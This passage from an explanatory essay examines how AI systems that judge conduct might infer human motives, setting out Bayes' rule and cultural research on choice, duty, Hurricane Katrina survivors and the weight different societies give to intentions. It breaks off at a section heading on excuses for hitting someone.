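# How AI systems represent the social, cultural and personal sources of human motives

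## What a motive is and how context enters a model of it

A motive is what moves a person to act, such as duty, concern for others, self-interest or the wish to do harm. Observers can't see motives, so they infer them from what a person does, the circumstances and their own assumptions about people. Their conclusions affect how much they praise or blame. Some software now makes similar judgements. A moral decision system is a program or scoring tool that produces or informs a verdict on conduct or on a person. Every such system has to treat motive somehow, even if only by leaving it out. People's motives vary with their relationships, culture and past, and so does how observers interpret them. A system built around one group's idea of motive may therefore misjudge people outside that group.

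### Motive, intention, reason and character

Suppose a woman drives her elderly neighbour to a clinic every Tuesday. Her intention is to get him there by nine o'clock. Her motive could be fondness for him, a religious duty, the hope that he will remember her in his will, or a wish to be well thought of on her street. The drive and the intention would be the same in every case. *How inferred motives shape moral judgements* (Carlson, Bigman and colleagues, 2022), a review of the psychological research, makes a similar distinction. It describes a motive as a psychological state that directs someone towards an end she actively wants. An intention is a plan for a particular action, and it arises from a motive together with beliefs about what the action will achieve. The woman's intention is therefore specific to the Tuesday drive, while her hope of an inheritance could also lead her to cook for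 her neighbour or keep his nephew away.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which a well-informed and impartial observer would see as favouring or justifying an action, from motivating reasons, which the person herself takes to favour it and which guide her. The fact that the neighbour can no longer drive is a normative reason to take him. It may also be her motivating reason, but it doesn't establish her motive, since a friend and someone hoping to inherit his house can both cite it. Character is the more lasting pattern in what someone wants and does. Observers look for motives partly to learn about character, because a motive helps them predict what the person will do next. A friend will probably visit if the neighbour goes into hospital, while someone hoping to inherit may stop driving him on the day she learns that the nephew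 gets the house.

Experiments show how much a motive can affect the praise a person receives. In one scenario that Carlson and colleagues describe, a man volunteers at a homeless shelter to win the affection of a woman who works there. In the comparison scenario, he volunteers at her coffee shop instead. In such comparisons, observers can judge helpers who act for personal benefit more harshly than people who did nothing helpful, a result that psychologists call tainted altruism. Observers also judge a liar more kindly when they think the person lied to protect someone else.

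People's motives can also affect how much others blame them. *Why Motive Matters*, an article on motive in criminal law, describes an experiment about a driver who causes an accident while speeding home to hide either an anniversary gift or cocaine. Participants blamed the driver with the cocaine more and more often named him as the primary cause of the accident, although his reason for hurrying made no difference to the collision. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, a review of when the mind behind an act matters to moral judgement, add that people also saw him as more reckless or selfish. An apparent motive can also lower people's opinion of a person without changing their opinion of the act. In another study in the review, people thought worse of the character of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with his own likeness than of one who asked for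 a cash bonus, though they judged neither request wrong.

Carlson and colleagues note that much of this research is limited because the experimenters told participants what the motive was. The results therefore show more about how people use a motive they have been given than about how they infer one. Most psychological research has also sampled populations that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), and other populations may not share their habits.

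### One duty, several motives

In the philosophical article *Same duties, different motives*, Breakey (2018) argues that people who behave alike often have different motives. That would make motives harder to model. He holds that moral codes share four core principles: do not harm others or interfere with their bodies and property, be honest, cooperate without cheating, and, within limits, help people in need. People's motives for keeping these principles vary enormously. Breakey focuses on what he calls a proximate motive, a lasting structure of values, feelings and beliefs that reliably gets a given person to do everything she takes to be her duty. A shopkeeper who is honest today because a good customer is watching does not have a proximate motive.

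In his example, Amy follows the four principles out of empathy. She feels its pull when she deliberates, it underlies all her duties, including those she would rather skip, and she considers it a fitting basis for them. Bob acts from universal love. Cathy feels the same love and follows the same principles, but she is a devout Christian who loves her neighbour because God commands it, so the love that is Bob's motive is one of her duties.

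Breakey's evidence for the shared core includes the Golden Rule, which scholars have found in Jewish, Muslim, Jain, Buddhist, Hindu, Christian and Confucian sources. Societies have routinely denied decent treatment to foreigners, slaves, infidels and women, and he allows that the agreement may hold only for how people treat their own group, or only for Western societies since the Enlightenment. He suspects that both restrictions are too crude, but his puzzle remains even if they are right, because peers in one civilization still behave the same way from different motives, such as honour, empathy, custom or fear of God.

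The evidence for that variety is mostly what philosophers have proposed and what individuals and cultures say about themselves. A critic could answer that a single motive, perhaps empathy, produces moral behaviour everywhere and that people misreport it in their culture's terms. Breakey replies that this requires a very deep distrust of introspection, and that psychologists who test which feelings cause moral behaviour keep finding several. That seems enough to establish more than one motive, but it does not establish his full list of dozens, which includes chivalry, ritual, taboo and the emulation of saints.

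He warns against assuming that other people share our motives, and the warning applies to engineers as much as to philosophers. A reader who recognizes Kant's description of reverence for the moral law from her own inner life has learned something about herself, but not that everyone else feels it. A designer who asks himself why anyone would keep a promise, and then builds his answer into software, is making the same assumption. Behavioural data may not reveal his mistake, because Amy, Bob and Cathy all keep their promises, whatever their motives.

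### Social, cultural and personal context

Three kinds of context bear on a motive. Suppose a woman gives an older man a lift. Social context is the relationships and roles in the situation, such as whether the man is her neighbour, former teacher or landlord. Cultural context is a group's shared norms and ideas, such as the understanding that the young owe such help to the old. Personal context is one individual's history, values and commitments. For example, the woman may once have left her own father to take the bus. Cultural context describes a group and doesn't determine what any one member is like, so people with different motives could easily live on the same street.

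Relationships affect the observer as well as the person observed. Kupfer and colleagues report that people judge the same misdeed less wrong when a relative or friend commits it than when a stranger does. They also cite work in which people attribute their own side's aggression to love of the group and the other side's to hatred. They found few direct tests of whether closeness changes the mental states an observer attributes to a wrongdoer, and they note that the research on kin and friends comes largely from Western settings where impartiality is a strong value.

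None of these findings settles how anyone ought to judge. In *Modern Moral Psychology*, Malle and Robbins separate the branch of moral philosophy that studies the psychological basis of morality, often with a view to what is right, from the empirical study of how people judge. A model of motives can belong to either side, and problems arise when its builders lose track of which. In an American study reviewed by Kupfer and colleagues, learning that a violation was an accident, or that the person had a good reason for it, reduced strong partisans' blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other party. Software that predicts this pattern describes strong partisans accurately, but if it assigns blame the same way, it has adopted their bias. The distinction also applies to a culture that its members admire. A model can record that the group ranks duty above inclination without ranking people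 that way itself.

### From an act back to a motive

The standard formal account of how an observer gets from behaviour to a mental state uses Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave it an influential form. Planning runs from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. An observer has the actions and wants the goal, so she runs the planning backwards: for each goal the person might have, she asks how likely these actions would be, and she combines the answer with how likely the goal was to begin with. With a motive m, an act a and a context c, the rule is

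P(m|a,c) ∝ P(a|m,c) × P(m|c)

The term on the left is the probability of the motive once the observer has seen the act. P(m|c) is the prior, the probability of that motive in this context before she sees the act. P(a|m,c) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with this motive in this context would do this. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every motive under consideration, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

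Baker and colleagues tested their version on animations of a figure moving through simple mazes. The figure could stay put or move in any of eight directions. The model gave each move a penalty proportional to its length, and also penalized staying still, until the figure reached its goal. In three experiments, people judged where the figure was heading as it moved, judged its earlier goals in retrospect, and predicted what it would do next. Baker and colleagues report that models of this kind matched people's answers with surprising quantitative accuracy. They also stress that inferring goals from actions has no unique solution unless the observer has strong prior knowledge about what people tend to want.

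The maze results support the rule as an account of how people infer goals, but they provide little evidence about how well anyone can infer motives that matter for praise and blame, such as duty. In a maze, figures heading for different corners take different paths, whereas the friend and the legacy-hunter drive the same road to the clinic. The formula is still useful here because using it requires stating every assumption.

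### Where context and assumptions come in

The sum in that calculation runs over a list of motives that the designer has to write. The probabilities add up to one, so a motive left off the list gets zero whatever the evidence, and its share goes to the listed motives. Psychologists do not agree on what the list should contain. In *Varieties of moral motivation*, Alfano compares several proposals. The best known is moral foundations theory, which lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and sometimes liberty. He objects that it has no place for obligations to family. He also says that liberty was added to separate American libertarians from American conservatives and does not replicate outside the United States, and that researchers typically could not tell the original five apart in a large cross-cultural sample. Alfano is openly hostile to moral foundations theory and prefers a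 rival theory, which derives seven kinds of morality from seven kinds of cooperation and puts family values first. But the replication failures are other people's results and do not depend on his hostility.

A list of motives can also be too short. In simulations for McKee's dissertation *The Structure of Moral Motivation* (2026), a model that sorted motives only into good and bad lost information and made less precise predictions than one with more dimensions. McKee developed the richer model, so an independent test would be useful. Some recent software automates part of the designer's choice of model. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes a model of the agent for each question and then adjusts it, but this leaves open where the candidate models come from.

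Context also enters a model through its prior. Carlson and colleagues cite evidence that people generally overestimate self-interest. For instance, when people are told about blood donors who were paid, they underestimate how many would have donated for free. Observers also differ in how common they think altruism is, and those who think it rare need less evidence to conclude that a helper acted out of self-interest. Designers of AI systems have to choose numbers for the prior. The system in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives the objects nearest an agent a higher prior probability of being its goal, which is reasonable for objects on a map. But designers choosing a prior for the motives of students, donors or defendants will tend to base it on the people they know.

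Then there is the link from motive to action. NIPE uses a common rule under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value for reaching the goal:

P(a|g,s) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Here g is the goal, s the present situation, Q the value of the action (the effort of reaching the goal that way, with a minus sign), and β a number for how consistently the agent picks the best option. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and at high β it almost always takes the route that needs the least effort. For a motive like duty, however, the best route depends on local norms. A dutiful daughter may be expected to earn good marks at school in one town and to mind the family shop in another. Carlson and colleagues report that American participants infer more self-interest when a helper's reputation gains from the help, while Japanese participants do not infer it from the gain alone. In terms of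 the formula, the simplest reading is that the Americans thought a gain in reputation was more likely if the motive was selfish than if it was generous, and the Japanese thought it about equally likely either way. A shared model of agency, meaning an assumption about where good action comes from, can also change how observers link motives to actions, as when they treat free choice as the mark of a real motive. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes another option, taking the likelihoods from a language model, which brings in whatever associations between motives and acts that model has learned from its training text.

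Bayes' rule can give the probability of a motive or intention, but not its moral weight, which a verdict also requires. Criminal law mostly gives motive no weight when deciding liability, as *Why Motive Matters* notes, even though motive changes what people think of the offender. Carlson and colleagues mention a study about a person who dislikes his parents but treats them well. Jewish and Catholic participants judged him more positively than Protestant participants did. All of them knew how he felt and behaved, so they disagreed about how much his feelings should count. Societies also differ in how much weight they give intentions relative to outcomes.

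### An invented example

In an invented example with invented numbers, a student studies hard every evening. A scoring system includes two possible motives, interest in the subject and duty to her parents. Its designer assumes that interest drives 80 per cent of students and duty 20 per cent, and that an interested student would work this hard with probability 0.6 and a dutiful one with probability 0.3. This gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for interest and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for duty. The probability that interest drives her is therefore 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.06), or about 0.89.

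Suppose that in the community where she actually lives, interest drives 30 per cent of students and duty drives 70 per cent. Students there express duty by studying, so the likelihood of her evenings at the desk is 0.5 if her motive is interest and 0.8 if it is duty. Multiplying each motive's share by its likelihood gives 0.15 for interest and 0.56 for duty. The probability of interest is therefore 0.15 / 0.71, or 0.21, so the same behaviour now makes duty the more likely motive.

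| Assumptions in use | Prior (interest / duty) | Likelihood of hard study (interest / duty) | Probability of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.89 |
| Her community's prior, the designer's link | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.46 |
| The designer's prior, her community's link | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Her community's | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.21 |

In the two middle rows, correcting only the prior or only the link leaves the estimate well above 0.21. The link also determines whether hard study counts as evidence for or against interest. Hard study raises the probability of interest from 0.8 to 0.89 under the designer's figures, but lowers it from 0.3 to 0.21 under the community's. If the designer had left duty to parents off the list of motives, no amount of data about this student would have added it. The community's figures are only a starting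 point for her. If she has been building radios since she was nine, that personal context justifies a higher prior on interest than her neighbours' children would get.

If the system infers motives correctly from the community's figures, and gives full credit for interest and half credit for duty, her expected credit is 0.21 × 1 + 0.79 × 0.5, or about 0.61. Under the designer's mistaken inference, it would have been about 0.94. The correct inference lowers her credit by roughly a third because duty still earns only half credit. A survey of students cannot settle whether duty to one's parents deserves half the credit of curiosity. That is a contestable moral position, and a follower of Kant might well rank duty above curiosity.

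Each of the cases that follow involves one or more of the four places where context enters a model of motives: the list of motives, the prior, the link from motive to action, and the moral weight. Some involve only one. For example, a study can show that two groups give the same intention different moral weight without showing which motives either group would infer. When a case involves several, we need to find out which of them a proposed correction changes.

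## Choice as a sign of motive: the anagram experiments and Hurricane Katrina

Anne and Annie go to the same high school in San Francisco, and both study hard. Anne, who is European American, studies because she wants to do well. Annie, who is Taiwanese American, studies because her parents expect her to become well educated. In *What moves people to action?*, a review of research on culture and motivation, Markus (2016) asks whose motivation is more powerful or more authentic. Many Americans would say Anne's, because it is her own. Markus, a psychologist at Stanford University, thinks this answer reflects where they live. In middle-class, college-educated North America, people commonly believe that the motivation for good conduct comes from a person's own preferences and values, and that grades, money and pressure from others weaken it. She argues that in most of the world, people act in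 response to particular people in their lives, those people's expectations, and shared norms about how to behave.

Observers who hold the North American belief will tend to treat choice as a sign of motive. They suppose that a girl who picked her own chemistry course cares about chemistry, and that a girl whose mother picked it is putting up with it. Markus warns that people who explain an action with a model of motivation that doesn't fit the other person may judge that person irrational, deficient or even immoral. Such observers have misjudged the link from motive to action, which is one of the four places where context enters a model of motives.

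### Two models of agency

Markus contrasts two models of agency, which people often apply to others without realizing it. Under the independent model, a person is separate from others and has stable attributes of her own. She acts well when she follows her own preferences and goals and controls what happens to her. Under the interdependent model, her relationships are part of who she is, and she acts well when she adjusts to the people close to her and does what her role requires. Asked why she did something, she might say it was the proper thing to do. Some of the research below calls them the disjoint and conjoint models.

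Markus says that interdependence differs from what Westerners usually mean by conformity. A daughter who studies because her parents expect it may find their expectations reassuring, and may also want to study.

People pick up a model of agency from the setting they live in. Markus traces these models partly to religion, politics and philosophy and partly to money. Middle-class Americans can afford to move and have many chances to choose, while working-class Americans have fewer options and rely more on family and friends. She describes studies in which researchers presented university to students as either a chance to chart their own course or a community to join. When the presentation included community, students found academic tasks less difficult, felt less stress and performed better.

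The models also affect how people explain the behaviour of others. *What Drives Whom?* (Hernandez and Iyengar, 2001), a review of research on culture and agency, describes experiments by Morris and Peng with Chinese and American participants. One picture showed a group of fish with a single fish slightly ahead. The Americans thought the single fish was leading the group, while the Chinese participants thought the group was chasing it away or rejecting it. When explaining mass murders, the Americans focused on the killers' mental instability and bad character, while the Chinese participants referred more often to social changes and bad examples. The two groups did not differ when they explained the movements of plain shapes, so the contrast seems specific to social life.

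### Puzzles that a mother chose

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiments on choice and culture in 1999. They ran the first in Japantown, San Francisco, with Anglo American and Asian American children aged seven to nine. In her talk *The art of choosing*, Iyengar explains that an experimenter called Miss Smith showed each child six piles of anagram puzzles. Children in the first group chose a pile and a marker to write with. Miss Smith told the second group which pile and marker to use. She told the third group, falsely, that their mothers had chosen for them. According to *indecision making*, an article about Iyengar's work, Miss Smith riffled through some papers and pretended to read out the mother's instructions.

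Each child in the second and third groups got the puzzles and marker that the last child to choose freely had picked. That kept the tasks the same across the groups, so children who chose could not do better simply because they had found the easiest pile. The matching isn't perfect, because only the children who chose got puzzles that they had picked to suit themselves. But this advantage would have helped choosers of either background, so it can't easily explain why the two sets of children reacted differently.

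The Anglo American children solved about two and a half times as many anagrams when they chose for themselves as when an adult supposedly chose, whether that was Miss Smith or their mothers. Some of the children were visibly embarrassed, and a girl named Mary asked, "You asked my mother?" The Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen, second best when they chose for themselves and worst when Miss Smith chose. One of them, Natsumi, tugged at Miss Smith's skirt on the way out and asked her to tell Natsumi's mother that she had done it just as her mother said.

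Iyengar and Lepper's second experiment used a computer game for learning mathematics. Hernandez and Iyengar report that the players were fifth graders and that the choices, such as the icon for a child's game piece, were unrelated to the mathematics. Some children chose for themselves, while for others the choices were supposedly made by their classmates or by third graders at a rival school. The European American children were more motivated and learned more when they chose for themselves than when either group chose for them. The Asian American children did best with their classmates' choices, less well with their own and worst with those of the rival school.

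In both experiments, the Asian American children did better when they chose for themselves than when a stranger or a rival chose for them, so the results don't support the common summary that Americans need choice and Asians do not. The Asian American children differed from the Anglo American children in how they responded to choices made by people they were close to. A teacher who learned that a mother had picked the puzzles, and concluded that her child would be less motivated, would have been right about the Anglo American children and wrong about the Asian American ones.

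The children were growing up in the United States, many of them with immigrant parents, so the results describe a fairly particular situation. The label "Asian American" also covers families with very different histories. The number of anagrams measures effort, but a child might work hard for her mother out of affection or fear.

Fu and Markus later ran a similar experiment with high school students. By Markus's account, the students failed a difficult test and then wrote about either their mothers or themselves before taking a second one. The Asian American students attempted and solved more problems after writing about their mothers, while the European American students solved more after writing about themselves. Markus takes this to vindicate Amy Chua's claim in *Battle Hymn of the Tiger Mother* that children succeed because their parents push and supervise them, though only for Asian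 Americans. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the study did not vary how the mothers behaved, and thinking about one's mother for a few minutes can be encouraging whether or not she is strict.

### Pens in Mumbai and California

Choice is a sign of motive only if people choose what they want. In *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) tested how closely the choices of college students in Mumbai and northern California matched their preferences. In one study, 30 students in each country rated how much they liked 64 ordinary things, such as shirts, cups and umbrellas. They then saw them in sets of four and said which one they would choose for themselves. The Americans chose the item they had rated highest in 73 per cent of the sets and the Indians in 63 per cent. The difference was larger with real pens that the students could keep. Of 49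 Americans, 84 per cent took the pen they had rated highest out of five, compared with 62 per cent of 60 Indians.

Savani and colleagues found no sign that the Indian students had vaguer tastes. In an earlier study, the two groups rated things about equally fast and gave the same answer about equally often when they rated them a second time. With the pens, the Indian students' ratings were further apart than the Americans'. They also weren't leaving the most expensive pen for someone else out of politeness. In a follow-up with 102 more Indian students, how much a student liked a pen predicted her choice, but how expensive she thought it was did not. The Indian students relied less on what they liked when choosing, which makes it harder for a program to learn people's preferences from their choices.

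Two more studies tested whether people value choosing itself. In the first, the experimenter either let students choose a pen or handed them one he said he had chosen for them. In the second, he let some students choose and then took the pen back with the excuse that it was his last of that kind. The Americans liked a pen more when they had chosen it, while the Indians liked it equally either way. A clerical error gave the two countries different rating scales in the second study, but the first used the same scale in both and found the same pattern.

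Savani and colleagues think the interdependent model of agency is the best explanation, and suggest that the Indian students may have been holding their preferences in check, though they had not tested this. They had tried several times to make the situation more social, for example by having students choose while a friend watched or choose a pen for the friend, but none of these changes affected how closely choices followed preferences. This is some evidence against the theory, since people who act with others in mind might be expected to choose differently when others are present. Savani and colleagues cite other work that supports the theory, in which Indian women chose different clothes after researchers brought up what their friends and family expected. They also cite a study in which practicality predicted Indian participants' choices better than it predicted Americans'. That finding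 suggests that some of the gap may come from practical concerns rather than deference to others, as when a student chooses a sturdy umbrella over a prettier one.

Savani and colleagues limit their conclusions to educated, urban, middle-class young people and to everyday purchases. The Mumbai students watched MTV and had money to spend, so the contrast might be greater elsewhere in India. It might also be greater for more important decisions. In a survey the paper mentions, about half of the Indian respondents said they would marry someone who met all their requirements but whom they did not love, compared with 5 per cent of the North Americans. An observer could therefore infer love from a wedding much more safely in North America than in India.

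### Who left New Orleans and who stayed

When Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans in August 2005, officials ordered people to leave, but many stayed. As the death toll rose, Michael Brown, the director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, attributed much of it to people who "chose not to leave". In *Why Did They "Choose" to Stay?*, Stephens, Hamedani and colleagues (2009) examined how far other Americans shared that view and how the survivors saw themselves.

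In the first of two studies, 461 observers completed an online survey. Of these, 144 were relief workers, such as doctors, firefighters and Red Cross volunteers, who had spent an average of three and a half weeks in the area. The others, 161 adults and 156 students, had followed the disaster from a distance. Nearly all the relief workers were middle class and 86 per cent were white. Every observer gave three words to describe the people who had left and three to describe the people who had stayed.

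Observers used words such as "intelligent" and "sensible" in 28 per cent of their descriptions of people who left, and words such as "dumb" and "foolish" in 15 per cent of their descriptions of people who stayed. Neither set of words appeared in descriptions of the other group. Observers also called the stayers inflexible or stubborn (27 per cent) and passive, helpless or lazy (9 per cent). Stephens and colleagues subtracted the number of negative words each observer used from the number of positive ones, giving a score between −3 and 3. The average was 0.72 for people who left and −1.75 for people who stayed. Relief workers were a little kinder to the stayers than distant observers were, and less admiring of the leavers. Meeting survivors may have changed their minds, or people who volunteer for relief work may have thought differently from the start.

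The observers knew that many of the stayers had been short of money or transport, and 52 per cent of their descriptions of stayers mentioned it. They also read two short stories about friendly, responsible, hardworking parents with two children. One parent had the means to leave and went to a friend's home in another state. The other had no close friends or relatives outside the threatened area and stayed at home. The observers rated how much sense each parent's behaviour made on a scale from 1 to 4, giving 3.87 to the parent who left and 2.65 to the parent who stayed.

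Someone without a car, cash or anywhere to go will probably stay whether she is brave, lazy, devoted to her neighbours or terrified. Since staying is about equally likely under every motive, Bayes' rule implies that learning she stayed should barely change an observer's opinion of her motive. Observers who infer laziness are treating staying as a choice when she had few alternatives. Some people could have left, and the argument is weaker for them. In the second study, 54 per cent of the stayers owned a vehicle.

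For that study, researchers interviewed 79 survivors about three months after the storm, 38 who had left before it and 41 who had stayed. Of those who left, 78 per cent were white, and all owned a vehicle. Of those who stayed, 71 per cent were Black. The stayers had an average income of $19,500, compared with $35,000 for the leavers, and on average had twice as many children. The interviewers asked the survivors to tell the story from the beginning, and coders who did not know the hypotheses then noted the themes in each account.

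| Theme in the interview | Left (%) | Stayed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Making choices | 50 | 22 |
| Assessing the risk | 79 | 32 |
| Planning ahead | 84 | 27 |
| Fear of losing independence | 45 | 12 |
| Being strong | 21 | 49 |
| Keeping faith | 24 | 51 |
| Caring for others | 16 | 37 |
| Connection to others | 21 | 66 |
| Had underestimated the hurricane | 58 | 88 |

The leavers described themselves much as the observers had, as people who planned and took control. The stayers talked about the effort of holding on, praying and looking after one another, which the observers had missed. The two groups did not differ measurably in mood, anxiety, substance abuse or satisfaction with life, and Stephens and colleagues conclude that the stayers' way of acting suited their circumstances and was not a symptom of poor mental health. With only 79 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference,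 but it gives no support to the picture of stayers as hopeless or defeated.

Stephens and colleagues attribute the harsh words to the independent model of agency. In their view, the observers assumed that a good person takes control of her situation, so they saw people who had not done so as failing to act at all. Other explanations include racial prejudice and the wish to believe that victims deserve what happens to them. Stephens and colleagues reply that prejudiced observers could have called the stayers immoral or dangerous, but the insults were mostly about inaction. This reply is only partly convincing. "Lazy" is also an old racist stereotype of Black Americans, and the most common criticism, stubbornness, suggests that people refused to leave rather than that they failed to act.

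Hindsight may also have influenced the observers. Most of the stayers said they had underestimated the storm, so an observer could think they misjudged it without being prejudiced. The study also had too few working-class or Black observers to show whether people familiar with the other model of agency would have been more generous. Stephens and colleagues predict that they would, but without that comparison the link between the observers' own model and their verdict remains an inference. The interviews have a similar weakness, because sitting out a hurricane gives people particular reason to think about strength and faith, and Stephens and colleagues accept that it probably reinforced those themes.

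The findings about the stayers' circumstances and the observers' verdicts don't depend on that explanation. The observers had the relevant information about money and transport, and most of their descriptions mentioned it, yet they still judged the stayers severely. Designers can't assume that giving a moral decision system more information about people's circumstances will improve its verdicts, because the system may not use that information when it links motives to actions.

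### Choosing and endorsing

Some psychologists object that the contrast confuses autonomy with independence. Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people everywhere need autonomy, and children who thrive on their mothers' choices look like a counterexample. Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues reply that autonomy means endorsing one's own action, while independence means not relying on other people. The opposite of autonomy in their sense is feeling controlled. Annie is autonomous if she agrees with her parents about the value of education, even though the idea came from them. Anne is not autonomous if she studies mainly because she would be ashamed of a low mark.

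In a 2003 study, Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues asked people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various cultural practices. In all four countries, people who followed the practices because they endorsed them reported greater well-being than people who felt pressured into them. The results are correlations, so happier people may find it easier to endorse their society's practices. Still, they make it hard to argue that autonomy in this sense matters only to Westerners.

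Miller, Das and Chakravarthy (2011) examined duty more directly by asking Indian and American adults about helping friends and relatives. The Americans associated less choice and satisfaction with helping when others strongly expected it than when others hardly expected it. The Indians associated about equal choice and satisfaction with both. So people can do their duty and feel that they have chosen to. Miller had made this point in 2003, describing a sense of "freely acting to meet the perceived requirements of duty" in a passage that Savani and colleagues quote. Markus agrees that doing what others expect often goes together with autonomy, citing the 2011 study in support, so the two camps differ less on this point than their slogans suggest.

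Self-determination theory and Markus's interdependent model explain the anagram results differently. A self-determination theorist can say that the Asian American children endorsed their mothers' choice and felt controlled by Miss Smith's. This explains the gap between those two conditions, but not why the mothers' choice worked better than the children's own. For that, the theorist can add that people also need close relationships, which the theory recognizes as a separate need. For Markus, the mother is part of the child's self, so we would expect her choice to have an advantage. The interdependent model also has to explain why the children's own choice worked better than Miss Smith's, which Hernandez and Iyengar attribute to children having no obligation to a stranger.

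The Anglo American children's results are harder for self-determination theory to explain. Most of these children presumably loved and trusted their mothers, yet they did no better when their mothers chose for them than when a stranger did. The theory can explain this if the children felt bossed about, and Mary's reaction suggests that some did. That leaves the question of why a mother's choice feels bossy to Mary and welcome to Natsumi, and the answer will probably involve something like a model of agency. The studies in Mumbai pose little difficulty for the theory. Someone who doesn't mind being handed a pen hasn't lost any autonomy, and the theory doesn't claim that people always take what they like best.

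Explaining effort by endorsement risks circularity. If a child works hard on a task that someone else chose, a theorist can always say that the child must have endorsed it. Researchers have to measure endorsement separately from performance to avoid this, as Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues did in their survey. To separate the two theories with an anagram experiment, researchers would also need to ask each child whether she agreed with her mother's choice, and compare the children who agreed with those who didn't.

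Whichever theory is correct, the distinction between who made a choice and whether the person endorses it is useful for modelling motives. A system that records only who made the choice will confuse a daughter who shares her parents' hopes with one who is afraid of her parents. The earlier invented example of the hardworking student listed "duty to her parents" as one motive. It should probably have listed two, since a student who embraces that duty is likely to behave differently after leaving home from one who resents it.

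### Differences within East and West

The researchers' own results count against assuming independence for Western people and interdependence for everyone else. Savani and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which middle-class European Americans liked pens they had chosen more than pens an experimenter had given them, but working-class European Americans did not. On this measure the working-class Americans resembled the students in Mumbai, although there is no reason to think the causes were the same. Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2010), in *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom*, connect such differences with upbringing as well as money, since middle-class American parents often take care to develop a child's personal preferences.

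Western countries also differ from one another. In her talk, Iyengar describes interviews with American and French parents whose newborn babies had died after the removal of life support. In France the doctors had decided whether and when to remove it, and in the United States the parents had. Up to a year later, the American parents were more likely than the French parents to express negative emotions, and some said they felt they had taken part in an execution. Yet when asked whether they would rather have left the decision to the doctors, the American parents all said no. The parents were not randomly assigned to a system, and the two countries differ in many other ways. But the American parents' answers suggest that people can value a choice that makes them miserable, which is another reason not to read too much into what someone chooses.

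One person can also switch between models. Hernandez and Iyengar describe an experiment with people with experience of both Chinese and American culture. After seeing American symbols, such as Superman or the Capitol, they tended to explain behaviour by individual character, and after seeing Chinese ones, such as a dragon or the Great Wall, they referred more to groups. Oyserman, Sorensen and colleagues similarly argue, from eight studies of perception with participants in Hong Kong, Korea, the United States and elsewhere, that national differences in whether people first notice a detail or the whole scene depend on whether an individual or a collective mindset has just been cued. Their tasks did not involve motives, so it is uncertain whether the finding extends to moral judgement.

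Hernandez and Iyengar acknowledge that their framework and the research behind it were biased in assuming that people in interdependent cultures lack personal agency and that collective agency only does harm in independent ones. Their counterexamples include B. R. Ambedkar, who came from an "untouchable" family and went on to write India's constitution, and Martin Luther King, whose movement united Americans in collective action. A model that relied mainly on either man's nationality to infer his motives would start with the wrong prior.

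## How much intentions count: the study of ten societies

A man in a crowded market walks off with a bag that isn't his. If he meant to steal it, most people will condemn him. If he mistook it for his own, people in Los Angeles will generally excuse him, but people in some other places will judge him about as harshly as they would a thief. People in both places may agree about what he intended but differ in how much it matters morally.

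Experiments in the United States and Europe have repeatedly found that people judge deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm, and many psychologists took this to be universal. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Martu of Australia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Tsimane of Bolivia, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in western Ukraine.

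### Deliberate and accidental wrongs

The researchers told 322 people short stories about four kinds of wrongdoing. A man takes someone's bag, hits someone in the face, puts insecticide in the community's water, or eats a food that people there disapprove of. In the deliberate version of a story, he knows what he is doing. In the accidental version, he might trip and strike the other person, or believe that what he is putting in the water is safe.

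Another pair of versions left out his intention and described his incentives. He had either a reason to do it, such as past quarrels with the man he hit, or a reason not to, such as wanting to make a good impression on him. Each participant heard one story in each version. They rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what other people would think of him. The three ratings rose and fell together, so Barrett and colleagues analysed them as one measure of severity.

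The incentives changed people's verdicts about as much as the stated intentions did, so Barrett and colleagues pooled the two contrasts into one comparison of "high intent" with "low intent". Pooling them makes the results harder to interpret for anyone who separates motive from intention. A participant who hears only about a grudge has to infer that the man meant to land the punch. If the grudge makes no difference to her verdict, she may have inferred the intention and given it little weight, or she may not have inferred it at all.

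Across the ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher verdict by about five. A participant with an even chance of placing an accidental act above a given point on the scale would place a deliberate one above it about 83 per cent of the time. The effect varied greatly with the type of wrong. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and by 7 for poisoning, but by only 1.5 for forbidden food, where the result just missed statistical significance.

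The effect of intent also varied between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and not significant overall among the Himba or on Yasawa. In the theft and poisoning stories, intent mattered a great deal to the two Western groups and little or not at all to the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans. Yet participants in every society considered theft and poisoning the most harmful of the four acts.

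Barrett and colleagues found that the effect of intent on moral judgments varied most between societies for theft and least for forbidden food. On their measure of this variation, theft scored 1.54, poisoning 0.50, battery 0.45 and forbidden food zero. One might have expected the most variation for food, because earlier research in Western countries had found that intentions matter less for violations of purity, such as eating forbidden food, than for harm.

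### Excuses for hitting someone

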